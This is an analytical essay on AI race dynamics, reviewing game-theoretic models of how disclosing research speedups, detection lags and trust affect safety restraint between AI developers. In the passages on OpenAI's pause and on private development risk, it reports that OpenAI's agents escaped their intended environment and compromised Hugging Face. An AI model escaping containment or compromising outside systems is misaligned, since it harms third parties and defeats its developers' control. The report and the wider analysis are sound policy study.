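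Until late 2025, Meta was one of the richest companies in the AI race but was not racing as hard as it could. It had room to do more without building anything. Outside estimates in mid-2025 suggested that it devoted only about half of its AI computing power to frontier AI and used the rest to recommend posts and advertisements. Late that year, the company made frontier AI a priority. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them as much computing power as anyone in the industry had. No evidence connects the change to a published research speedup.

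Zuckerberg's soup is also a sign of how scarce good researchers are. A rival's announcement may show a company how to manage with fewer of them, though it can't increase the supply. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed help, because AI agents now handled much of that work. A competitor short of engineers could read this and spend more on computing power for its agents. It would then be limited less by its number of researchers and more by its supply of chips.

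### Moving chips from customers to research

A developer that can't buy more chips can still use more of the ones it has for research. In Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three developers, Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, which puts the research and training share at about 60%. Over parts of the same year, the share was about 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. That left Z.ai with almost no computing to shift to research, and Anthropic with a good deal.

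If Anthropic had moved half of its customer computing to research, its research computing would have grown by a third. Under the square-root assumption used earlier, its software would have improved about 15% faster with the same staff. The company could have done this without borrowing money or adding a data centre. News of a rival's progress could probably change how a company divides its computing between customers and research faster than it could change any other limit on speed.

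Anthropic would have lost customers by doing so, though, and the loss would be greater now. In the second quarter of 2026, the company took in about two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, up from 67 cents at the end of 2025. The 2025 spending figures rest on press reports of the company's projections, so the exact split is uncertain.

OpenAI and Anthropic were already committed to automated research. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan too, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The size of a rival's speedup could still affect how many customers the two companies are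 willing to disappoint.

### Care over safety

Pachocki also wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. This suggests he thought the industry was close to that speed. Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced he was leaving the company and accused it and OpenAI of racing straight to superintelligence.

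Yet OpenAI had slowed down only weeks earlier. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, it paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment in August and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki promised that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling where necessary. A company that has stopped work for safety's sake is not going as fast as it can, and it could restart that work on hearing that a rival was pulling ahead.

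The objection that developers already race as hard as they can is weakest on safety, because a company with every chip in use can still skip tests. It applies best to reckless companies, which have little caution left to give up. Careful companies could give up more under pressure, so a published speedup may do the most damage to the developers that safety advocates most want to protect. It is less clear how careful those developers are when acting alone. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but would not slow its development unless the rest of the industry did too.

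A company at full effort may also find it hard to slow down. Anthropic's October filing listed $630 billion of computing contracts, and the company could not cancel 70% of them by value. It must pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it, so slowing down would be expensive even if the public demanded it. News can't speed up a company that is already at its limit, but that doesn't mean news is likely to slow it down.

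### Governments

Kokotajlo's claim is much less plausible for governments than for companies. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". A government that acted fully on that belief would do far more than refuse to slow its companies. It could lend them public money, speed up grid connections, direct scarce chips to one project or merge the companies' research. Epoch AI estimated that AI investment would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equivalent to about 3% of American GDP, but technology companies were leading the spending.

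Each of these measures would raise the limits on what companies can do. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic were both at full effort when a speedup became public, they could be moving faster a year later because the news had alarmed officials in Washington. Kokotajlo himself expected the White House to become involved in any AGI project, partly because the project's leaders would ask it for help with security.

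His argument about espionage also covers only part of what might happen in China. Spies may tell a few officials that an American company has doubled its research speed, but those officials may doubt the report or have other uses for their budget. If outside evaluators publish the figure, Chinese companies and ministries that want more money for AI will see it too, and can cite it openly in their requests.

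## What rivals do when they learn who is ahead

News of a speedup also helps rivals judge where they stand, and a company may decide how much safety work to skip based on how close it thinks its competitors are. Researchers have studied this choice with race models, in which each team trades some safety for a better chance of finishing first. In the best-known model, the race gets more dangerous as teams learn more about each other. In a later model, learning about rivals adds danger only if a small lead almost guarantees victory.

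### When the strongest team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Going from complete safety to no precautions adds one point to a team's score, which matters a lot if µ is 0.5 and less if µ is 2.

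A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore depends on how bad a disaster would be, as well as on how much the teams dislike each other. If a company values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −10, losing is one point worse than winning and a disaster is eleven points worse, so its enmity is 1/11, or about 0.09.

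When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead. If it is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, it chooses

safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

When enmity is 0.8, a leader with a narrow lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. With a lead of 0.6 the chance falls to 25%, and with a lead of 0.8 or more the leader takes every precaution.

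If the leader were more careful than this, the runner-up would cut its own precautions and overtake. Suppose the leader with the narrow lead raised its safety to 0.5. The runner-up could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.25 and accept a 75% chance of disaster. At that level, winning and losing are both worth 0.05 to the runner-up, so it has no reason to overtake.

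Armstrong and colleagues compared this with a race in which each team knows only its own capability. A strong team then expects to win and can be careful, while a weak team takes risks. But a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. They also considered teams that don't even know their own capability. Each thinks it is as likely to win as the others, so none is desperate. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

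| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The paper concludes that information increases the danger mainly because, in its model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. But a company that publishes its speedup already knew it, so publication moves the race from each team knowing only its own capability to every team knowing all of them. That raises the risk from 33% to 42% for two bitter rivals and makes almost no difference with five. It lowers the risk from 78% to 67% when enmity is moderate and cutting corners helps a lot, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues pointed out. They thought complete ignorance was fairly realistic in 2013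 because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. It is much less realistic for companies that now measure how much their own agents help them.

### When luck plays a part

In real research, the team with the most resources can choose the wrong approach and lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this kind of luck to a race between two states. They kept the trade-off between capability and safety, but gave each state a

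chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 50% of the time when decisiveness is 0, 55% when it is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

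The effect of disclosure depends on how close the rivals are. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was the most dangerous condition only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that, the race was more dangerous when each state knew only its own capability.

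Decisiveness matters so much because it determines how much a close rival can gain by being careless. If two states know they are level, one of them can give up 0.01 of safety and raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points when decisiveness is 20, but by only a quarter of a point when it is 1. As decisiveness falls, states that know they are close soon decide the gamble is not worth taking. A weak state that knows only its own capability is slower to change, because it expects a wide gap with its rival, so a small drop in decisiveness barely alters its chances. It keeps taking risks, and because luck now matters more, it sometimes wins.

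In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager wrote that "there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive". Even then the hazard may be small. In their main example, the risk becomes almost the same in the two conditions, about 49%, as decisiveness grows without limit. They also observed that leading AI companies regularly published capabilities results and still invested in safety, contrary to the earlier model. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much those companies would have invested if they had known less about each other.

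In other models, too, close races are usually the dangerous ones. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. Racing is the only stable outcome mostly when the states are nearly level and think losing is worse than a catastrophe. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause rational in more cases. But a wide gap is not always safe, because sometimes the leader pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap increases the risk if enmity is high.

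### How decisive the race to automate research is

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI research, but the formula shows what a value of 6 would mean. Suppose two companies are equally capable, and one drops every precaution while the other takes them all. The reckless company has a lead of 1, and it wins 99.8% of the time if decisiveness is 6, compared with 73% if decisiveness is 1. So publicity would be the greater danger, as in the main example, only if a company could be almost sure of beating an equally capable rival by dropping every precaution.

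Rivals that learn who is ahead look unlikely to cut safety work to gain speed, if the main thing they would free up is computing power. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies going through a period of automated research that lasts 18 months at full speed. Each devotes half of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety. By his figures, a company that moved the whole 5% to capability research would finish only about half a month sooner.

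But safety work can also slow a company down. OpenAI's pause after its agents escaped in August 2026 held up part of its frontier development, and a company that refused to train a stronger model until it understood the last one could lose many months. The longer it takes to make a model safe, the more a reckless rival gains by skipping that work. The race could therefore be highly decisive for a company considering a long slowdown, even if it is indecisive for companies choosing between a little safety work and none.

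Automated research may also make a given delay matter more. If a rival stays three months behind the leader while both speed up to ten times today's pace, the gap between them grows to what would now be thirty months of progress. Whether that decides the race depends on what the leader can do with its advantage in three months. Selling better products for that long probably wouldn't knock a rich competitor out of the race, but disabling its computers might.

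Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while nobody knows how to build a technology and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important work on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the bomb would take, and it was spending far more on it. AI research seems somewhere in between. Companies know that their agents help, but experts still disagree about whether progress will explode or will stall once people become the bottleneck. On this view, publishing how much AI speeds up research is safer now than it will be near the end of the race.

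A race can be fast without being very decisive. Gan set the value of a lead in his model so that the companies would choose to spend half their computing on research. At that setting, a company six months ahead of two level rivals wins the prize about 44% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. Competition for the prize still explains most of the racing, and under a common rule on research spending the companies would take 69 months instead of 18. These numbers come from a scenario, so they don't measure how decisive the real race is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racers may overestimate what they would gain by winning. Correcting that mistake would make every race in these models safer, though by lowering enmity rather than decisiveness.

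A published speedup may change rivals' beliefs about how decisive the race is. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast could persuade another company that research agents reliably turn computing power into progress. If that company also believes it is level with Anthropic, it holds the two beliefs that make the race most dangerous. But the figures published in 2026 were better evidence that automated research works than that either Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead. Anthropic reported how much code its engineers merged and OpenAI reported how long its agents ran, so nobody could use those numbers to rank the two companies.

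### How people behave when they fall behind

The models assume that teams calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 choices made by 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won a prize worth £2.

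A winner who had played Unsafe could lose all earnings from the game, a risk that losers did not face. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. When it was 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

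The result in the title came from a later search for patterns. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds by a factor of about 1.3, from 50% to 57%. The effect of position was barely statistically significant, and it was slightly reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of the rival's last move and the player's position both fell just short of significance.

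The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's carelessness than that falling behind makes them careless. Companies might therefore react more strongly to news that a competitor has skipped its safety tests than to news that it is ahead. But the experiment can't show whether hiding progress would help, because players could see their rival's position in every treatment. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone. An executive with billions of dollars at stake may also behave differently from someone playing for £2.

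AI agents are not a good substitute for the executives. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and found that the models varied in how they responded to being ahead or behind. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race.

At least one case suggests that companies react quickly to each other's progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's account of how it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone outside the company had made a breakthrough. OpenAI acted without an official announcement, so silence might not have stopped it. However, the episode shows only that a company redirected its research, not that it cut safety.

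### The number of competitors

News of a speedup can also change how many companies are in the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two bitter rivals to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when everyone knows all capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a model in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more companies, they spend more of it on speed, and whoever reaches AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

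They also found that when the number of competitors is below a critical level, a company expects to benefit from reaching AGI. With more competitors, companies keep racing even though each would expect reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI but still build it.

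In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of companies is below the critical number, because they spend some of the extra money on safety, but more dangerous if the number is above it. Announcing a speedup could therefore have opposite effects on safety depending on whether it helps two existing leaders raise money or helps ten startups enter. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues did not model announcements, and nobody knows what the critical number would be in the real industry.

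### What the models leave out

Most of these models fix each team's resources in advance, so news can't attract new investors or government help. They also assume that teams unsure of their rivals' capabilities still know how likely each level is, so they never panic over a lead that doesn't exist. The second assumption probably makes secrecy look safer than it is.

A company can also choose what to reveal. Ding modelled a company that has found a dangerous capability in its own AI and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps people defend themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the company has made progress. Companies with valuable leads lose the most if the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. Because the rival knows this, it reads less into a warning. It may still speed up if it thinks it can catch up, but news of an insurmountable lead would discourage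 it. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, found that very large rewards for winning can also make firms hide their breakthroughs. If the prize looks bigger as automated research advances, companies may voluntarily stop publishing.

Revealing a method has a different effect from revealing a lead. In Gan's model, if every company published its research findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Real companies publish late and keep much of their work private, so this slowdown is unlikely. A company that publishes a speedup figure without the method behind it keeps its lead, and its rivals learn that they need to catch up.

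The race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues also let each team choose its level of safety only once, unlike models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which rivals adjust their speed over time. With only one choice, a company can't slow down in response to seeing a rival do so. The first two papers' models therefore leave out one of the main benefits that supporters of transparency hope for.

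## How quickly a breach must be seen for mutual restraint to hold

A company that slows down only if its rivals do has to find out whether they have. How quickly it must find out depends on how much a rival could gain in the meantime by breaking the agreement. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University modelled this in two 2026 papers. In both, two firms earn more as their technology improves, but progress also raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Unlike the teams in one-shot race models, these firms can watch each other and respond. The detection lag is the time it takes one firm to learn that the other has changed speed.

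### Stopping in full view

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that each firm develops at full speed until it stops, and that it can't start again. A firm that has stopped still earns money from its existing technology, but less as its rival's technology improves. The risk depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

Suppose another month of development always raises a firm's profits by 5% if its rival has stopped. The monthly risk of disaster is 1% at first and rises by one percentage point a month. After four months, the gain and the risk are equal, so a firm whose rival had already stopped would stop too. Fudenberg and Koh showed that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past this threshold. A firm that is still developing at four months knows that its rival will follow if it stops, so it can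 end the danger by stopping. The same reasoning works with more than two firms. Once the others have stopped, the last firm has no reason to continue. The firm before it knows this, so it stops too, and so on back to the first.

Perfect observation limits the race, but the firms still take risks before they reach the threshold. In this example, they run about an 11% chance of disaster over the four months. The threshold also comes later if being slightly ahead wins a firm many more customers. With some kinds of profit, the firms stop at different times before the threshold, but the leader never stops earlier than a monopolist would.

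### Slow news

A firm that stops first loses more the longer its rival takes to notice. Until then, the rival keeps improving its technology and taking the firm's customers, and the risk of disaster continues. Fudenberg and Koh model this lag as random, with a known average. If the average is too long, endless racing is stable, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. Endless racing makes disaster certain eventually. But a long lag doesn't guarantee endless racing, because there are also stable outcomes in which both firms stop.

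If each firm learns quickly enough what the other is doing, endless racing is no longer stable. Each would still rather stop second, so both may keep racing past the threshold for a while. The expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay in learning what the other firm is doing.

The lag before a firm learns that its rival has stopped racing can be long without making endless racing stable. In the paper's main numerical example, two racing firms would meet disaster after one period on average, yet endless racing is stable only if the average lag is more than 15 periods. With a 15-period lag, a firm that stops has only about a 6% chance that its rival will find out before disaster strikes. Stopping is still worthwhile because a firm is worth ten periods of current profit if both have stopped and only 1.2 if both race forever. This calculation assumes that the rival will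 certainly stop when it finds out.

### Doubt about the rival

Fudenberg and Koh then assume each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational. A rational rival will stop when that benefits it, while the other type never stops. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Two rational firms can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But faster news can also make an agreed date fail, because a firm loses little by continuing until it hears that the other has stopped.

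An example with fairly mild numbers shows both effects. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 per period and the risk of disaster is 0.2 per period while anyone is developing. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.15, and its rival's lowers them at 0.1. By the paper's formulas, a firm is worth 10 periods of current profit if both firms stop now, 4 if both race forever, and 2.5 if it stops and its rival never does. If trust is 50%, stopping on the agreed date is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The value of the alternatives depends on the lag.

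| Average lag | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for news that the rival has stopped | Stop first, with no agreed date | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 periods | 6.25 | 6.09 | 3.39 | 4 |
| 5 periods | 6.25 | 6.29 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 2.5 periods | 6.25 | 6.55 | 4.38 | 4 |

If a firm learns of its rival's actions after an average lag of 8 periods, it does best to stop on the agreed date. With a lag of 5 periods, it does slightly better by waiting to see whether its rival stops. Waiting protects it from stopping while its rival races on forever, and the only drawback is the extra risk it runs until the news arrives. Both firms reason this way, so neither stops on the date. Neither wants to stop first either, because stopping first is worth 3.75 and racing forever is worth 4. The shorter lag therefore ends the agreement without giving either firm another reason to stop. With a lag of 2.5 periods,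 stopping first is worth 4.38, so endless racing is no longer stable.

In general, outcomes fall into three zones. When trust is low, nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. When it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing forever are both stable. When it is high, two rational firms may still fail to stop, but the probability of this is at most

(threshold odds / actual odds)²,

where the odds are the chance that the rival is rational divided by the chance that it is not, and the threshold odds are the lowest at which stopping first pays. In the example, the actual odds are 1. With a lag of 2.5 periods the threshold odds are about 0.67, so the limit is 44%. With instant news it would be about 6%. Restoring restraint can therefore take much faster detection than it takes to make one firm willing to stop first.

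Fudenberg and Koh illustrated the same reversal with odds of 0.09, or trust of about 8%. In their example, the agreed date fails once the average lag drops below 2.3 periods, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag drops below about 0.56. At such low trust, more than 99% of pairs would include at least one firm that never stops, so the reversal hardly affects the chance of disaster. It matters more in the milder example, but there it happens only if trust is between about 43% and 54%. If trust is higher, faster news moves the firms straight from the intermediate zone to the high one. The reversal is a reason to build trust as well as monitoring, but it is a weak argument for secrecy because few combinations of trust and lag produce it.

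### Keeping pace with safety research

Most proposals for restraint don't require a permanent stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change its speed at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past development, so a firm that develops at full speed for two periods gains two units. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, the risk depends on how far the leader has gone.

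Two firms that start at the threshold can race at speed 1 or pace themselves at speed g. Each unit of capability a firm gains raises its own profits by α and lowers its rival's by β, which is smaller than α. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Firms develop models privately and deploy them L periods later. A new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed, so L is the detection lag. Each firm keeps to the pace as long as every model it has seen from its rival is on pace. If it sees a breach, it races from then on. A firm that cheats therefore has L periods before its rival responds, and in that time it builds a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival never closes.

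Both payoffs below are measured in units of a firm's profit at the start. Keeping to the pace forever is worth

P(0) = 1 / [r − g(α − β)].

Cheating is worth

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp[−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)] ds + exp[β(1 − g)L] × ∫_L^∞ exp[−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)] ds,

where Λ(s) is the total risk built up after s periods of racing, so exp[−Λ(s)] is the chance that no disaster has happened yet. The first integral covers the time when the rival is still pacing. The second covers the time after it has found out and both firms are racing, and the factor in front of it is the extra profit from the lasting lead.

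The gain from cheating always increases with the lag, so pacing can hold only if B(L) is no greater than P(0). Proposition 4 of the paper distinguishes three cases, which are simplest when the risk above the threshold is a constant h per period.

- If h is less than (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't hold at any lag. Both firms would rather race together than pace together.
- If h is at least that high but less than (1 − g)α, pacing can hold up to a maximum lag L*, at which B(L*) = P(0).
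- If h is (1 − g)α or more, pacing can hold at any lag. The danger is so great that a firm would rather keep to the pace even if its rival would never notice a breach.

When the risk grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace h in the first and third cases with the constant risk that would make racing equally unattractive. The second case also requires the highest possible risk to be below (1 − g)α.

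Both firms racing is also stable, however long it takes to detect a breach. A firm that slowed down alone would lose profits without reducing the risk, because the risk would depend on its rival's more advanced technology. Quick detection makes mutual restraint possible, but each firm still has to expect the other to hold back.

### How long the lag can be

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, g is 0.5 and r is 0.25. Keeping to the pace is then worth 1/(0.25 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 1/0.15, or about 6.67. Pacing can't hold if h is below 0.10, and it can hold at any lag if h is 0.25 or more. In between, the formula for cheating becomes

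B(L) = 1/(h − 0.10) − [1/(h − 0.10) − 1/(h + 0.05)] × exp[−(h − 0.10)L].

With h at 0.15, this is 20 − 15 × exp(−0.05L). It equals 6.67 when exp(−0.05L) is about 0.889, which gives a maximum lag of about 2.4 periods. The same steps give the following results for two other levels of danger.

| h | Chance of disaster in one period above the threshold | Value of cheating if the lag is 2 periods | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
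|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 11% | 7.6 | 0.9 periods |
| 0.15 | 14% | 6.4 | 2.4 periods |
| 0.20 | 18% | 5.1 | 5.9 periods |

When the danger is greater, restraint can hold with slower detection, because danger lowers the value of cheating but not of keeping to the pace. Two firms that stay at the threshold run no risk, so keeping to the pace is worth 6.67 in every row. A firm that cheats earns extra profits only until disaster strikes, and much of the extra comes late, because its lead lasts after the rival finds out. When h is 0.12, a racing firm can expect about eight periods before a disaster, and a lead of 0.45 units is enough to make cheating worthwhile. When h is 0.20, it can expect only five periods, and cheating is worthwhile only with a lead of about 2.9 units.

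Faster safety research allows restraint to hold even when a breach takes much longer to be seen. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while h stays at 0.15, the longest tolerable lag grows from 2.4 periods to 5.6, because the firms give up less growth by pacing and a firm that cheats pulls ahead more slowly.

AI research acceleration shortens the longest tolerable detection lag if it mainly helps capability research. If AI agents made full speed 10% faster but did not speed up safety research, that lag would fall from 2.4 periods to 1.1. Even if they sped up safety research by the same 10%, it would fall to about 1.8, because a side that cheated would gain more ground before anyone noticed. Monitoring that is fast enough today may therefore be too slow once research speeds up.

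The real-time length of a period depends on how fast racing pays off. With α at 0.5, racing for one period against a rival that stood still would raise a firm's profits by about 65%. If that takes a year, and the other rates are also yearly, 0.9 periods is nearly 11 months. If it takes three months, 0.9 periods is less than three months. Some disclosures in 2026 took longer than that. News that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold took almost four months to reach the public. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving covered a year of progress, so it would be poorly suited to detecting a breach within weeks.

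None of the rates in this example comes from data on AI companies. The example can show what makes the tolerable lag longer or shorter, but not how fast real monitoring needs to be.

### Unequal firms and larger groups

Restraint is probably harder to sustain than the case of two equal firms suggests. If one firm is ahead, the plan in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* requires it to hold back while the other catches up. Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case without a lag in which the leader starts 0.1 units ahead. If the leader expects both firms to pace themselves once they are level, it slows down willingly. If it expects its rival to keep racing, slowing down until they are level is worth 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, while racing at once is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore races, even though the difference is only about 1.5%. When safety research is far behind the leader, the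 leader races whatever it expects its rival to do.

The firms may also differ in how easily others can observe them. A firm's temptation to cheat depends on how long its own breach would stay hidden, so a firm that opens itself to inspection removes its own temptation but not its rival's. If one firm's breach would be discovered in a month and the other's in a year, pacing can hold only if a year is short enough to deter cheating. One firm's openness could still raise its rival's trust, which matters in *Racing to Ruin*.

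More competitors also make restraint harder. If each of four rivals independently has a 90% chance of being rational, the chance that all four are rational is 66%. The argument for stopping at a known threshold extends to any number of firms, but only if all of them are rational and see each other's decisions immediately.

### Disagreement about the danger

The models assume that both firms know the risk, but AI developers disagree widely about it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the kind of game developers are in depends on how likely they think a disaster is, and that at very low estimates both sides prefer to race. In the worked example, likewise, a company that put h at 0.08 would not keep to the pace however quickly its rival could detect a breach. If one company puts h at 0.20 and the other at 0.12, the less worried company sets the limit, and the longest tolerable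 lag is 0.9 periods rather than 5.9.

Uncertainty therefore usually makes restraint harder, unless the firms that doubt the danger are also the easiest to observe. Evidence about risk could change the tolerable lag as much as better monitoring does. Reports of serious failures would lengthen it if they persuaded the less worried firm, and reassuring reports would shorten it. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care only about their own lost profits. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

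Greater danger favours restraint only if restraint removes the danger. In the July draft of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh considered a risk that continues after everyone has stopped. A firm then compares its gain from going further with

(rate at which the risk is rising) / (discount rate + current risk).

Suppose the risk is rising by one percentage point a month and the monthly discount rate is 1%. If the current risk is 1% a month, another month of development reduces a firm's value by about half, so the firm won't continue for a 5% gain. If the current risk is 30%, another month reduces its value by only about 3%, so the firm, with little left to lose, continues. The models therefore give more reason for optimism about dangers that firms can still avoid than about dangers they have already created.

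*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that a hidden model is harmless until its developer deploys it. OpenAI's agents showed in August that a model can do damage during its development. If private development were risky from the start, a developer that cheated would face that risk before it earned anything, so cheating would be less attractive. The public would also be in danger before rivals could see the breach.

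### Leaks and false reports

An inspector who can tell how fast a company is moving may also learn its methods. If those methods leak, both companies can race faster, which could halve the tolerable lag, as in the 10% example above. A leading company that expects leaks may refuse inspection.

Leaks could also make restraint easier. If a rival could copy all of a cheat's progress as soon as it discovered the breach, the cheat would have no lasting lead. By the same arithmetic, with h at 0.15, the longest tolerable lag would then rise from 2.4 periods to nearly 6. In practice, copying takes time and leaks also happen when no one has breached, so leaks probably make restraint harder overall. This favours monitoring that reveals a company's speed but not its methods.

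False reports are more damaging. If they let a company hide a breach forever, the lag would be infinite. With h at 0.15, cheating would be worth 20, three times as much as keeping to the pace, and only a risk of 0.25 or more would hold the company back. In his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, Clark read *Racing to Ruin* as showing that companies need to share information about their AI development and need tools to verify it. He compared this with nuclear arms control. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that an embedded evaluator, who tracks a company's internal work, could shorten or eliminate the lag.

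A company that can prove it will keep its word could reduce the need for fast detection. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals should slow down when a company credibly commits to slower, safer development. But such a commitment is hard to believe if nobody can check it.

False alarms are also a problem. In both papers, evidence that a rival has changed course is always correct. Real evidence is noisier, since a jump in benchmark scores might come from a lucky discovery made at the agreed pace. Companies that answered every suspicious result by racing forever would eventually start a race by mistake, and that prospect makes the agreement worth less from the beginning. They could wait for more evidence before responding, but that would lengthen the detection lag.

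## What AI companies have offered to do if rivals slow down too

AI companies and their employees have proposed several conditional slowdowns, in which one party slows down only if its rivals do too. Under one proposal, rivals would need to see a failed safety test, and under another, the date a model finished training. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors work inside their companies since the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work without waiting for anyone else.

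### From coordinated pausing to Davos

Early proposals made a slowdown depend on a particular discovery. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) suggested that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, hold back its release and keep related research unpublished. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had studied the capability and added adequate safeguards.

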